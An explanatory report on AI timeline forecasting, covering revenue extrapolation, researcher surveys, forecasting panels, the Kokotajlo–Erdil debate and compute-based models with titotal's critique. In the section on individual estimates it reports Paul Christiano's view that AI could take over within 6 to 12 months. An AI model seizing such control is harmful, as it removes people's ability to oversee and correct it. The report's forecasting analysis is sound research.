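| Tenfold a year | June 2027 | October 2027 | October 2028 |
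| Fivefold a year | November 2027 | April 2028 | September 2029 |
| Threefold a year | June 2028 | January 2029 | March 2031 |
| Fivefold at first, with the growth rate falling by a third at each doubling | March 2028 | January 2029 | December 2034 |
| Fivefold at first, with the growth rate falling by half at each doubling | July 2028 | March 2030 | 2055 |

A tenfold error in the revenue threshold shifts the forecast date by 17 months if revenue grows fivefold a year, and by 25 months if it grows threefold.

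The last two rows use a pattern from ordinary software companies. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* cites data from the investor ICONIQ on fast-growing software companies with revenue above $50 million, whose growth rates tend to drop by a third to a half each time revenue doubles. Fivefold annual growth is a rate of 400%, so it would fall to 200–267% after one doubling. If growth slows like this, a threshold of $500 billion still gives a date in 2028, but $10 trillion could be decades away.

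Anthropic has not followed this rule so far. Its revenue grew 800% in 2025 and has since doubled about three times, so under the rule its growth should have slowed to between about 100% and 240% a year. Its annualised rate in the third quarter was about 370%. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* argues that very long timelines would require growth to slow dramatically, and that the burden of proof is on people who predict this. But successful companies' growth normally slows, and Anthropic's slowed sharply in the latest quarter. The burden of proof seems to fall at least as much on anyone who extrapolates fivefold growth to $10 trillion.

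### Other things that affect revenue

An AI company's revenue equals its compute, times the share of that compute that serves customers, times the revenue per unit of compute serving them. The company can raise any of these three factors without a better model.

Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that compute spending grows fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. For revenue to grow faster than that, customers have to get a larger share of the compute or pay more for it, and the share can't go above 100%. In the example where revenue grows fivefold a year, Anthropic spends about $400 billion a year on compute when its revenue reaches $1 trillion. When revenue reaches $10 trillion, it spends nearly $3 trillion a year, and each dollar of compute has to bring in twice as much revenue as now.

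Todd explains why compute could earn far more. An H100 chip costs about $2 an hour to rent and can run roughly ten AI workers as capable as GPT-5. If AI matched a human remote worker, Todd thinks the rental price could rise towards a typical white-collar wage in the United States, about $50 an hour. Because this 25-fold increase depends on AI being able to replace such workers, it could explain how revenue reaches $10 trillion after the milestones, but not how it gets there before them.

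Changes in how a company divides its compute can also mislead forecasters about when AC will arrive. Suppose a company cuts the share of its compute that serves customers from 60% to 40% so that it can run more experiments. If nothing else changes, revenue falls by a third while AI progress speeds up. Companies should want to do this as AI makes their researchers more productive, if Tadepalli's argument about R&D compute is right. Revenue growth could therefore slow because AC is close, and a forecaster who extrapolated the slowdown would wrongly predict a later date. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its fit leaves out the share of compute that serves customers and the profit margin on it, but says it tried to allow for them when choosing the growth rate.

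When prices fall, revenue can understate how much work AI is doing. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. If revenue grows fivefold in a year while prices fall that fast, customers are buying 65 times as much AI in total. One reader of the AI Futures Project's update pointed out that capability could keep rising while competition between similar models drove revenue down. A forecast based on revenue would then predict automation too late.

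Another reader worried about the opposite error, that revenue could grow while capability stood still. This reader argued that much of the revenue in 2026 comes from businesses running trials and from vendor financing, in which a seller funds its own customers' purchases. Trials that don't work eventually end, so this objection is weaker against growth that lasts for years than against growth over a few quarters, the period that matters for a forecast of AC in 2027. High revenue also doesn't mean that customers pay more than the service costs to provide. Fortune reported that Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, which the company blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts.

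Slow adoption is probably the largest complication. Customers take time to discover what a model can do and to change how they work, so revenue would keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving. You and Bye estimate that if combined revenue passed $300 billion in 2027 and capabilities then froze, AI would still eventually become a trillion-dollar industry. In that case, a company could reach a $1 trillion threshold without having an AC.

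Adoption can produce a burst of revenue growth, as it did at OpenAI. The company's revenue was $28 million in 2022, most of it from before ChatGPT, and reached an annualised $1 billion in 2023, but growth slowed to threefold in 2024. The coding agents that took off with Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025 may be producing another burst. You and Bye consider it an open question whether each improvement in capability starts its own wave of adoption or whether demand for AI as a whole levels off.

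Defenders can answer part of this objection by looking at how quickly revenue reaches the threshold. They accept that models only a little better than today's might earn $10 trillion a year after another decade of adoption. But earning that much by 2029 would suggest a more capable AI, because businesses would not have time to rebuild themselves around one that still needed a lot of human help. An AI that could take over a person's job would spread much faster. The argument is strongest for very high revenue reached very soon, and much weaker for AC at $500 billion, which is only about seven times what Anthropic was earning in the third quarter.

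Most of this revenue also has little to do with AI research. Claude Code, the Anthropic product closest to an AC, had passed $2.5 billion in annualised revenue by the AI Futures Project's April update, while the whole company was earning several times that. Coding brought in more than the Claude Code figure, because programmers also use Claude through other companies' tools. Revenue could still grow quickly because AI became good at customer service or legal drafting, with little effect on when it could replace Anthropic's engineers. A reader of the update commented that a company can also sell much more AI without getting closer to AI that works without human coders. The forecasters consider time horizons a more direct measure of coding ability than revenue, and none of the simple extrapolations that Lifland and colleagues used in November to forecast a SAR was based on revenue.

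Finally, a company earns nothing from customers for a model until it releases it. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before its announcement. A consistent delay of about six weeks would hardly matter, because revenue growing fivefold a year rises only about 20% in that time. But a company may keep the first AC for its own research, to stay ahead of competitors or because it considers the model too dangerous to sell. Revenue would then come from older models and might not indicate that AC had arrived.

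## Surveys of researchers, forecasting panels and individual judgement

People estimating a date can allow for things that revenue and benchmarks don't measure, such as a company's plan to keep its first AC to itself or an imminent government intervention. Organisations have collected such estimates from thousands of machine-learning researchers at a time and from teams of five. Some also ask superforecasters, people who were unusually accurate in past forecasting tournaments, which were mostly about geopolitics.

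| Method | Who answers | How many answers become one | Reward for being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass survey | Authors of machine-learning papers | Average of everyone's probability curves | None |
| Interview study | 5 to 25 AI researchers | The interviewers count recurring themes | None, and answers are anonymous |
| Repeated panel | Experts, superforecasters and the public | Median of each group | The organisers can see who was accurate on short-term questions |
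| Prediction platform | Anyone who signs up | Median, with more weight on recent forecasts | A public score, sometimes prize money |
| Forecasting team | A few experienced forecasters | Median of the members' medians | The team's reputation |
| Named individual | One person | No combining | Personal reputation |

### Mass surveys and their wording

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published machine-learning papers. The first survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), went to 1,634 people who had published at two leading conferences, and 352 replied.

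The surveys asked about complete automation in two ways. Some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated the same for every occupation. The organisers fitted a probability curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and reported the year in which the average reached 50%.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
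|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

An occupation is made up of tasks, so the forecast date for automating all occupations should be no later than the date for automating every task. In the 2023 survey it was 69 years later, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) calls this gap surprising. The order of the questions may have contributed. Before the question about all occupations, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. Picturing a surgeon's whole job probably brings more obstacles to mind than the phrase "every task" does.

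Whether the question asked about tasks or occupations affected the estimated date more than seven years of news did. Between 2016 and 2023, the date for tasks moved 14 years earlier, a fifth of the gap between the dates for the two wordings. The date for occupations moved 26 years later, then 48 years earlier in a single year. ChatGPT came out during that year, which may explain why the date moved earlier, but a date that moves by decades between survey rounds can't reflect a firm belief.

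Respondents gave much earlier dates for narrow tasks. In 2023 they gave AI at least a 50% chance of being able, by 2028, to build a payment-processing website from scratch and to download and fine-tune a language model without help. These milestones are closer to an automated coder (AC) than the automation of all human labour is, but each is a single project rather than a whole job.

Answers also depend on whether the question asks for a probability or a year. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, used both forms. One asks how likely human-level AI is within 10 years or 40 years, and the other asks how many years it will be until the probability reaches 10%. Someone who answers "10%" to the ten-year question should answer "ten years" to the other. In practice, people tend to give later dates when the question fixes the years, so AI Impacts uses both forms and averages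 the results.

Small changes in how a milestone is defined, such as what share of tasks counts as "nearly all", can also shift a forecast by decades. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent gave AI an even chance of being able to automate 90% of human tasks within 25 years and 99% within 50 years.

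The choice of conference affected every forecast in that survey. People at a conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates, with less uncertainty, than people at the two general conferences. A low response rate can also bias the results, and this bias can't be detected from the replies alone. Suppose 60% of respondents expect some milestone by 2040, but only 40% of nonrespondents do. At the 2016 survey's response rate, the true figure for the whole field would be 44%.

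The 2023 answers are now mainly of historical interest because respondents gave them before coding agents were very useful. AI Impacts' surveys are still the best evidence of how easily experts' forecast dates change when the question is asked differently.

### Interviews with AI researchers

Interviewers can ask people for their reasons, which mass surveys mostly leave out. David Owen of Epoch AI interviewed eight researchers about which parts of AI research AI would take over, and when. Leibowich and colleagues asked five what would hold progress back if AI did all the research. The largest interview study, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), is based on interviews with 25 people in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were academics.

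Seventeen of the 25 interviewees described AI first becoming very good at coding and then gradually taking over research. Fifteen distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought AI could already produce plenty of ideas and that the difficulty was telling good ones from bad. A PhD student argued that great ideas are rare, that even experienced researchers struggle to recognise them, and that models learn what is typical instead of what is exceptional. These interviews took place before models matched the best human experts in TasteVal, though that test did not require models to choose the research problem.

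Most researchers at leading companies saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The company researchers said they had seen one objection after another turn out to be wrong. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, in which talk of an intelligence explosion (a feedback loop in which AI builds better AI, faster each time) can make a person look like a crackpot. Company researchers' views deserve extra weight because they also see unreleased models. But people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to take those jobs, and their employers need to impress investors, so it's impossible to tell from interviews how much each of these factors affects what they say.

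The counts are rough. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 took part, about one in seven. They found ten of the 25 through personal contacts and recommendations. One author identified the themes alone, and Claude sorted participants into the categories used for the charts.

Another of the study's results is relevant to forecasters who rely on public evidence. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected a public release. The most common reasons given for internal use were to avoid helping competitors and to save scarce compute for research. Ten participants mentioned the companies' need for revenue and investment as a reason for public release.

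### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute's three-year Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same people repeatedly (*Introducing LEAP*). The experts include AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) presents it as a way to map what these groups believe about AI and why.

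The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's latest dates for AGI, from its eighth wave in April and May 2026. To count as AGI, an AI must outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90% of the valuable tasks that don't require physical work. It must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The question resolves when more than half the panel agrees that such an AI exists.

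The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100 and, if it does happen, a median year of 2050. The second figure leaves out the futures in which AGI doesn't arrive this century. If $G(t)$ is the probability of arrival by year $t$ given that AGI comes before 2100, the overall probability is

$$F(t) = 0.8\,G(t)$$

This gives only a 40% chance by 2050. For $F$ to reach 50%, $G$ has to reach 62.5%. The experts put $G$ at 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so the overall median is around 2057. This is approximate because it combines medians from separate questions. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a conditional median of 2047.

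Parts of LEAP's wording make its date later than a date for TED-AI would be. An AI that a company kept for its own research would not count, and the panel would need time to notice and agree. Another part makes the date earlier, because the AI only has to beat 90% of professionals, not match the very best. These differences might account for several years of the gap between the experts and the AI Futures Project, but hardly for the full two decades.

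The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizons are closer to the work of an AC. The median expert expected an 80% horizon of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened, which implies a doubling time of about seven months. But the median expert did not expect an eight-hour horizon until 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes about 1.2 doublings, so the doubling time would have to lengthen to at least two and a half years. The experts probably answered the two questions separately without checking their answers for consistency, though many may have expected a sharp slowdown. The superforecasters expected an eight-hour horizon by 2028, which requires a milder slowdown.

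Three days before the survey closed, METR published an 80% time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, nearly the figure experts expected for the end of the year.

An earlier wave, in November and December 2025, covered AI research itself. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best model to solve 33% of the problems on a very hard programming benchmark by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached that level soon after the survey closed. Forecasters disagreed widely, and a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60%. The median expert also gave a 50% chance that, by the end of 2032, at least three companies with five or fewer employees would each report a valuation of at least $10 billion. Such companies would probably need AI to do most of their engineering.

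LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can track which groups change their views. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters raised their estimate of AI's importance in 2040 about twice as much as experts did, on a ten-point scale of how much technologies change society. In the December wave, experts tended to predict more progress than superforecasters where the groups disagreed. But by May, superforecasters predicted earlier dates than experts for both AGI and eight-hour tasks.

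The Forecasting Research Institute made a mistake in reporting LEAP's first results. It had asked what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that a scenario of "rapid progress" best matched events. The experts' average answer was 23%, which the Institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But a forecaster who is sure that progress will fall between "moderate" and "rapid" might expect 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" and still see almost no chance that most of the panel will. After readers objected, the Institute revised its post and its report. For the AGI question in the eighth wave, it avoided the problem by asking for the probability that more than half the panel will agree.

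According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, LEAP's ninth and tenth waves turned to AI's risks and benefits. The panel's forecasts of when AGI will arrive therefore predate METR's November assessment of Anthropic, which changed many individuals' minds.

### Prediction platforms and Sentinel

Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast, rewards accuracy with points. Platforms like it use scoring rules that make honesty the best strategy. In the simplest one, the Brier score, a forecaster who gives an event probability $p$ receives a penalty of

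$$(p-x)^2$$

where $x$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who truly believes the probability is 30% can expect a penalty of 0.21 for saying 30%, and 0.25 for saying 50%.

The newsletter *AGI Timelines* reported in February 2026 that the median forecast on Metaculus's main AGI question was 2031, with a 25% chance by 2027. For most of 2025 the median had been 2032 or 2033. AGI as defined in this question is closer to TED-AI than to an AC or a SAR.

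Scoring forecasters works much less well for questions about AI automation than for next month's election, because they may wait years for the result and might not care about points if AI has transformed the world by then. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions on four platforms. Forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. A good record on ordinary questions is encouraging, but forecasters have no earlier cases of automated AI research to practise on.

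AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary forecasting questions, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026). Researchers don't yet know how well this carries over to unusual questions, such as conditional ones, which ask what would happen if some other event occurred. Many questions about AI timelines are conditional because they assume that nobody slows AI down.

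Sentinel, a team that watches for signs of large-scale catastrophes, uses language models to sort through millions of news items a week, and its forecasters then estimate probabilities. Earlier in 2026 they estimated when an AI would be much better than the best human at every cognitive task, assuming no deliberate slowdown and no catastrophe. Their five medians were 2030, 2030, 2031, 2038 and 2050, as Sentinel told a reader who asked for them. Sentinel reported the middle one, 2031. Averaging them instead would have given nearly 2036, about five years later.

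A reader objected that "much better" was too vague, since their own estimate could range from a few years to a few centuries depending on what it meant. Sentinel replied that a regular newsletter needn't worry much about the exact definition. A loose definition is defensible for tracking how opinion changes from month to month, but it makes the date hard to compare with anyone else's.

Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that in November Sentinel moved its median date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. If the same five people took part, the median could have moved this far because the three with the earliest dates each moved two or three years earlier, while the other two stayed at 2038 and 2050. At least half the team now expects superhuman AI by about 2028, but the median doesn't show whether the sceptics have changed their minds.

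### What Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about

Named individuals can explain their estimates and answer objections. In late November 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, discussed theirs on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. According to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, they mainly disagree about how likely an intelligence explosion is to produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the probability above 50%, and Erdil puts it at around 20%.

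Both accept that AI is improving quickly. Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. Yet Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040. Their forecasts differ because of what Erdil calls the software-only singularity, a scenario in which the feedback loop runs on a fixed amount of compute and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data, and lasts long enough for a company to make perhaps ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks there isn't enough evidence for such a strong loop.

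Kokotajlo considers it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027, and expects progress then to accelerate, probably a lot. Present weaknesses, such as AI's need for far more data than people use to learn the same thing, would disappear fairly quickly as research sped up. Erdil could accept Kokotajlo's date for a SAR and still reject this last step. If $A$ is AI research being automated in time and $E$ is an explosion that produces AI better than every expert before 2029, then

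$$P(E) = P(A)\times P(E \mid A)$$

If automation has an 80% chance of happening and an explosion has a 70% chance of following it, the chance of both is 56%. If the chance of an explosion following is only 25%, the chance of both falls to 20%. Two forecasters can therefore agree on when AI will take over research and still disagree widely about how likely an explosion is. These percentages are illustrative, not the two men's own figures.

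Evidence such as METR's assessment of Anthropic bears mainly on the first factor. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that people with late dates usually doubt the step from a SAR to TED-AI, because AI would still have to gather data in fields outside AI research. METR's assessment has no evidence about that step, so it gives people who doubted it no reason to change their minds.

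Forecasters can also interpret the same benchmark differently. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* argues that this was a crucial difference between Lifland and Erdil when Erdil expected automation to take decades. A forecaster may predict a late date because they expect slow progress on benchmarks, or because they think high scores are weak evidence of human-level ability. Better scores should change the first forecaster's mind, but not necessarily the second's.

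Patel notes that Kokotajlo and Erdil don't consider their probabilities hugely different, and they agree that even Erdil's is high enough to justify serious preparation. Evidence four times as likely in a world heading for an explosion as in one that isn't would raise Erdil's probability from 20% to 50%, because it would move the odds from 1:4 to 1:1.

Other informed people gave dates for different events that month. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at a little under 50%. Mowshowitz also reports that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. These estimates conflict less than they seem to, because a SAR, superintelligence and a takeover are separate events, which Mowshowitz warns people often mix up.

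### How independent the estimates are

Averaging many opinions works best when people make separate mistakes. If each forecaster's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and the errors of any two have correlation $\rho$, the average of $n$ forecasts has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

With a correlation of one half, five forecasters are worth 1.7 independent ones, and even a thousand are worth fewer than two.

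AI forecasters rely heavily on the same few sources. Several researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues used METR's time horizons to describe the path to automated research, and one counted the doublings left before AI could do 40-hour tasks. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues brought their SAR dates forward to 2027 because of METR's report on Anthropic, and Mowshowitz describes many others revising their dates in response to it. If METR has misjudged Anthropic's pace, all of these forecasts are wrong in the same direction. Forecasters also influence each other directly. In August 2025, Kokotajlo gave a median of the end of 2029 after a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt, according to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed*.

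Some of the figures are also unstable. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raises the estimated chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, and warns that these guesses shift a good deal on further reflection.

Knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone good at putting probabilities on dates, as the 69-year gap between researchers' forecasts for tasks and for occupations shows. Superforecasters are skilled at estimating probabilities, but mostly on questions about politics and current events. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and the public underestimated recent progress the most, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Optimism helps company leaders raise money, but they may also have reasons for caution,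 because announcing that AI will soon automate research invites regulation. Readers therefore can't correct leaders' predictions by a fixed amount.

### Bottlenecks and politics

A trend line continues at its old rate unless someone adjusts it, but people can judge whether the conditions behind it will last. Eleven of the researchers in Field and colleagues' study mentioned compute as a possible limit on automated AI research, and five mentioned data. Some thought more engineering would get around the compute limits, while others saw physical barriers to explosive growth. A forecaster who knows about a delayed data centre or a failed training run can account for it before it shows up in any score.

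Politics can be included as well. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of a SAR by the end of 2028 if nobody slows AI down, a 20% chance if governments or companies do, and a 30% chance of such a slowdown. The overall probability is

$$0.7\times 0.6 + 0.3\times 0.2 = 0.48$$

If the chance of a slowdown is 60% instead, the result falls to 36%, although nothing about the technology has changed.

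But people may be least reliable on these questions. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues that well-known AI forecasters earned their reputations by taking technical trends seriously, and did worse on politics, geopolitics and culture. Nardo expects those areas to matter more in future, and thinks methods that work for forecasting technical progress often fail there. If forecasters separate the date they expect from technical progress alone from the chance of a slowdown, readers can keep the date and use their own estimate of the chance.

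## Models that combine several kinds of evidence

Time horizons, uplift and revenue affect one another. If AI speeds up research, all three will probably rise faster, and a shortage of chips could slow all three. Extrapolating each trend separately misses these connections, so several groups have written models, which are sets of equations that link compute, human researchers and AI's own help to the rate of progress. A computer runs the equations many times with different guesses for the uncertain numbers, and the spread of the results is the forecast.

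### Forecasts anchored in compute

The oldest forecasts of this kind compared computers with the human brain. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, estimated how many operations a brain performs each second and projected when computers would match it. The 1988 forecast was 2010, and in 1999 Moravec moved it to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used similar reasoning around 2000 and predicted the late 2020s.

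Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report estimated how much compute it would take to train, rather than run, something like a brain. Cotra also counted improvements in algorithms as an equivalent amount of extra compute. Her median date for AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution was 2050.

Tom Davidson's 2023 Full Takeoff Model added AI's effect on AI research, which Cotra's report had left out. Davidson kept the brain-based estimate for full automation, divided software and hardware research into many tasks, and guessed how much more effective compute AI would need to do all of them than to do a fifth of them. As AI takes over tasks in the model, research speeds up. Epoch AI's GATE works similarly but also models how AI changes the wider economy, which then pays for more chips. With their original settings, Davidson's model gave 2040 and GATE gave 2034. Newer data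 moves Davidson's date to the late 2020s or early 2030s, because compute and algorithms improved faster than expected.

These models are only as good as their estimate of the compute required, and a brain is a doubtful guide to what an artificial network needs. By 2025, forecasters could instead base that estimate on measurements of how well AI did programming tasks.

### The AI 2027 timelines model

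For *AI 2027*, Lifland and Jurkovic forecast the arrival of the superhuman coder in two ways. The first, time-horizon extension, started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes and extrapolated it to the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Lifland's median estimate of the required horizon was 10 years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years, and Jurkovic's median was six weeks. Lifland gave a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last, a 45% chance that doubling times would stay constant and a 10% chance that they would lengthen. The model also sped up progress as AI began helping with research. With this method, both forecasters got a median arrival year of 2027.

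Their second and preferred method, "benchmarks and gaps", began with the date when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench's research problems, then added the time needed to close each remaining gap between those problems and real work. The table gives the median estimates of Lifland and of FutureSearch, a forecasting company, in months of progress at the 2024 rate.

| What AI still has to learn | Lifland | FutureSearch |
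|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take a person about a month | 18 | 12.7 |
| Codebases of more than 500,000 lines | 3 | 11 |
| Working from a vague description, without ready-made tests | 6 | 18.3 |
| Several projects that depend on each other | 1.4 | 2 |
| The particular work of AI companies | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Being 30 times as fast and cheap | 6.9 | 13.5 |
| Anything the forecasters had overlooked | 5.5 | 14.7 |

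The medians add up to about three and a half years for Lifland and just over six for FutureSearch, before accounting for any speedup from AI. The method gave overall medians of 2028 for Lifland and 2032 for FutureSearch. Most of the difference comes from skills that no benchmark measured at the time, so the forecasters had to rely mostly on judgement.

### titotal's critique and the reply

In June 2025 the computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the equations and the code. It focused mainly on the superexponential curve, which reaches an infinite horizon after $D/(1-r)$ = 45 months, where $D$ is the first doubling time of 4.5 months and $r$, here 0.9, is the length of each doubling relative to the one before. The formula doesn't include the starting horizon or the horizon required for a superhuman coder, so the curve would go from a nanosecond to a trillion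 years in under four years. When a Reddit user ran the full simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date was still in 2026, though the median moved to 2035.

The forecast depended heavily on $r$, yet Lifland and Jurkovic fixed it at 0.9 in every superexponential run instead of allowing for uncertainty. METR's data covered only 11 models, too few to determine $r$. titotal fitted two curves to the data, each with three adjustable parameters, and they matched it about equally well. By 2030, one curve reached an infinite time horizon and the other reached a horizon of a few months.

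titotal also ran the model backwards. It implied that in 2022 AI research had gone at about 0.6 times the speed it would have had without AI, which makes no sense if AI was at worst a little help. The second method had a different problem. The write-up fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation didn't use it, and the forecasters had entered their own dates for when AI would master the benchmark. Lifland answered that the curve had informed those dates.

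The AI Futures Project paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. The strange result for 2022 came from a bug. The model was supposed to interpolate the part of the research speedup above 1x, but it interpolated the whole speedup. Halfway from 1.1x to a superhuman coder's 8.5x, it therefore used the geometric mean of those two numbers, 3.06x, when it should have used 1.87x:

$$1+\sqrt{0.1\times 7.5}\approx 1.87$$

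Correcting this made the median about nine months later. Together, the corrections prompted by titotal and another reader, plus a few the group made on its own, moved Lifland's median for the time-horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029. The estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

The group kept the superexponential curve and now thinks 45% was too low. It reasons that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, and that the skills for very long tasks, such as planning and noticing mistakes, carry over from one task to another. It replied to the nanosecond example that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also assume the first doubling takes longer, because the difficulty of a doubling depends on what AI can already do.

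That answer removes the absurdity, but it requires knowing how hard each doubling is, which nobody had measured. Lifland estimated it partly from experience with coding projects, and found that the chosen curve sped up too much at short horizons. The group kept the curve for its simplicity but changed the median value of $r$ to 0.92. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, that small change alone moves the date when the horizon becomes infinite from 45 months away to 56.

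titotal's broader complaint was that people should not base life decisions on a model with so little behind it. The group replied that people have to decide whether to go to law school anyway, and that a flawed model plus intuition is better than intuition alone. This is reasonable as long as readers can see which parts are intuition. In April 2025 that was difficult, because a widely shared graph of the forecast did not come from the model at all, as its authors later agreed.

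### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project published a replacement in December 2025. Its central quantity is effective compute, $E$, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, $S$. The forecasters enter the future growth of compute and of the human workforce, and the model calculates how fast $S$ improves.

The first step is coding. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger fraction $f$ of coding tasks. The fraction follows an S-shaped curve that levels off at 105% by default, so that at some point AI can do everything. (If it levelled off at exactly 100%, people would always be needed for something.) The company then assigns its coders and its AI agents to wherever they help most. Tasks can barely substitute for one another, so the ones that AI can't do hold back the rest. If AI did its share instantly and every coder moved to what was left, the model's default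 settings would make coding faster by a factor of

$$(1-f)^{-3/4}$$

Automating 50% of the tasks gives 1.7x, automating 90% gives 5.6x, and automating 99% gives 32x. Most of the gain therefore comes from the last 10% of tasks, and an AI that does 90% of the coding is still far from being an AC.

Faster coding lets researchers run more experiments, but only up to a point, because experiments also need compute. The forecasters were very unsure how much even unlimited coding labour would speed up research, and their 90% interval ran from 2x to about 200x.

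The next part of the model is research taste, which determines how much the company learns from each experiment. The model assigns a value of 1 to the median researcher and 3.7 to the best in a thousand. AI moves up this scale as effective compute grows, and it replaces the researchers it has overtaken. Overtaking the weakest researchers hardly changes the company's average taste, but once AI is better than nearly everyone, further improvements in its taste raise the average by almost as much.

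Taste, $T$, times the rate of experiments, $X$, gives research effort, and software efficiency grows according to

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = T\,X\,S^{1-\beta}$$

where $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If $\beta$ were zero, constant effort would keep software improving by the same percentage every year. With a positive $\beta$, the percentage shrinks unless effort grows. Higher efficiency raises effective compute, which raises both $f$ and $T$, and the cycle starts again.

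With Lifland's median settings, the old model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, assuming superexponential growth, while the new one predicted December 2031. About two of the five extra years come from AI helping less with research in the new model before coding is automated. The old model didn't include the effect of ideas getting harder to find, so an AI that doubled research effort would have doubled the pace of software progress forever. Slower growth in compute and staff, the need for compute to run experiments, and new estimates for other settings added roughly a year each. Most of the shift came from thinking differently about the problem, and relatively little came from news about AI.

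The August 2026 version similarly corrected for the time a company needs to train a new model before it can benefit from better algorithms. This made very fast progress after AC less likely.

### Three ways to set the requirement for an Automated Coder

The forecasters have to set separately how capable an AI must be to count as an AC, because none of these equations determines it. In December they based that level on time horizons alone. Since August they have used three methods to set it, run the model with each, and mixed the results.

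| Evidence | What the forecaster has to supply | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | The horizon an AC needs, and how much easier each doubling gets | METR measures it directly | Possibly no finite horizon is enough |
| Coding uplift | Today's uplift and how fast it is growing | It is clearer what value an AC implies | Today's value is itself uncertain |
| Revenue | The leading company's revenue when AC arrives | Companies' sales are hard to fake | Much of it has little to do with coding |

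With time horizons or revenue, the forecaster extrapolates the trend against capability, measured here by effective compute, instead of calendar time. Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon is 10.7 doublings short of one work-year, the horizon assumed for an AC. If each tenfold increase in effective compute produces three doublings, reaching an AC takes about 3.6 tenfold increases. That would take 3.6 years if effective compute grows tenfold a year, the same as if the horizon doubled every four months. It would take just over five years if growth slows to fivefold a year, and less than two if AI's help raises growth to a hundredfold a year.

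Uplift enters the model differently from the other evidence, because the model already predicts it. The forecaster enters how much AI speeds up coding now and how long the gain above 1x takes to double. From these two numbers, the model calculates how difficulty is distributed across coding tasks, and then when AI could do all of them. It also calculates the uplift at AC, which is a guess in the simple extrapolation.

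Each forecaster chooses their own weights, and the group puts the most weight on uplift. It argues that the level of uplift that corresponds to an AC is clearer than the corresponding time horizon or revenue, and that the gain in uplift above 1x seems to grow more nearly exponentially with effective compute than time horizons do.

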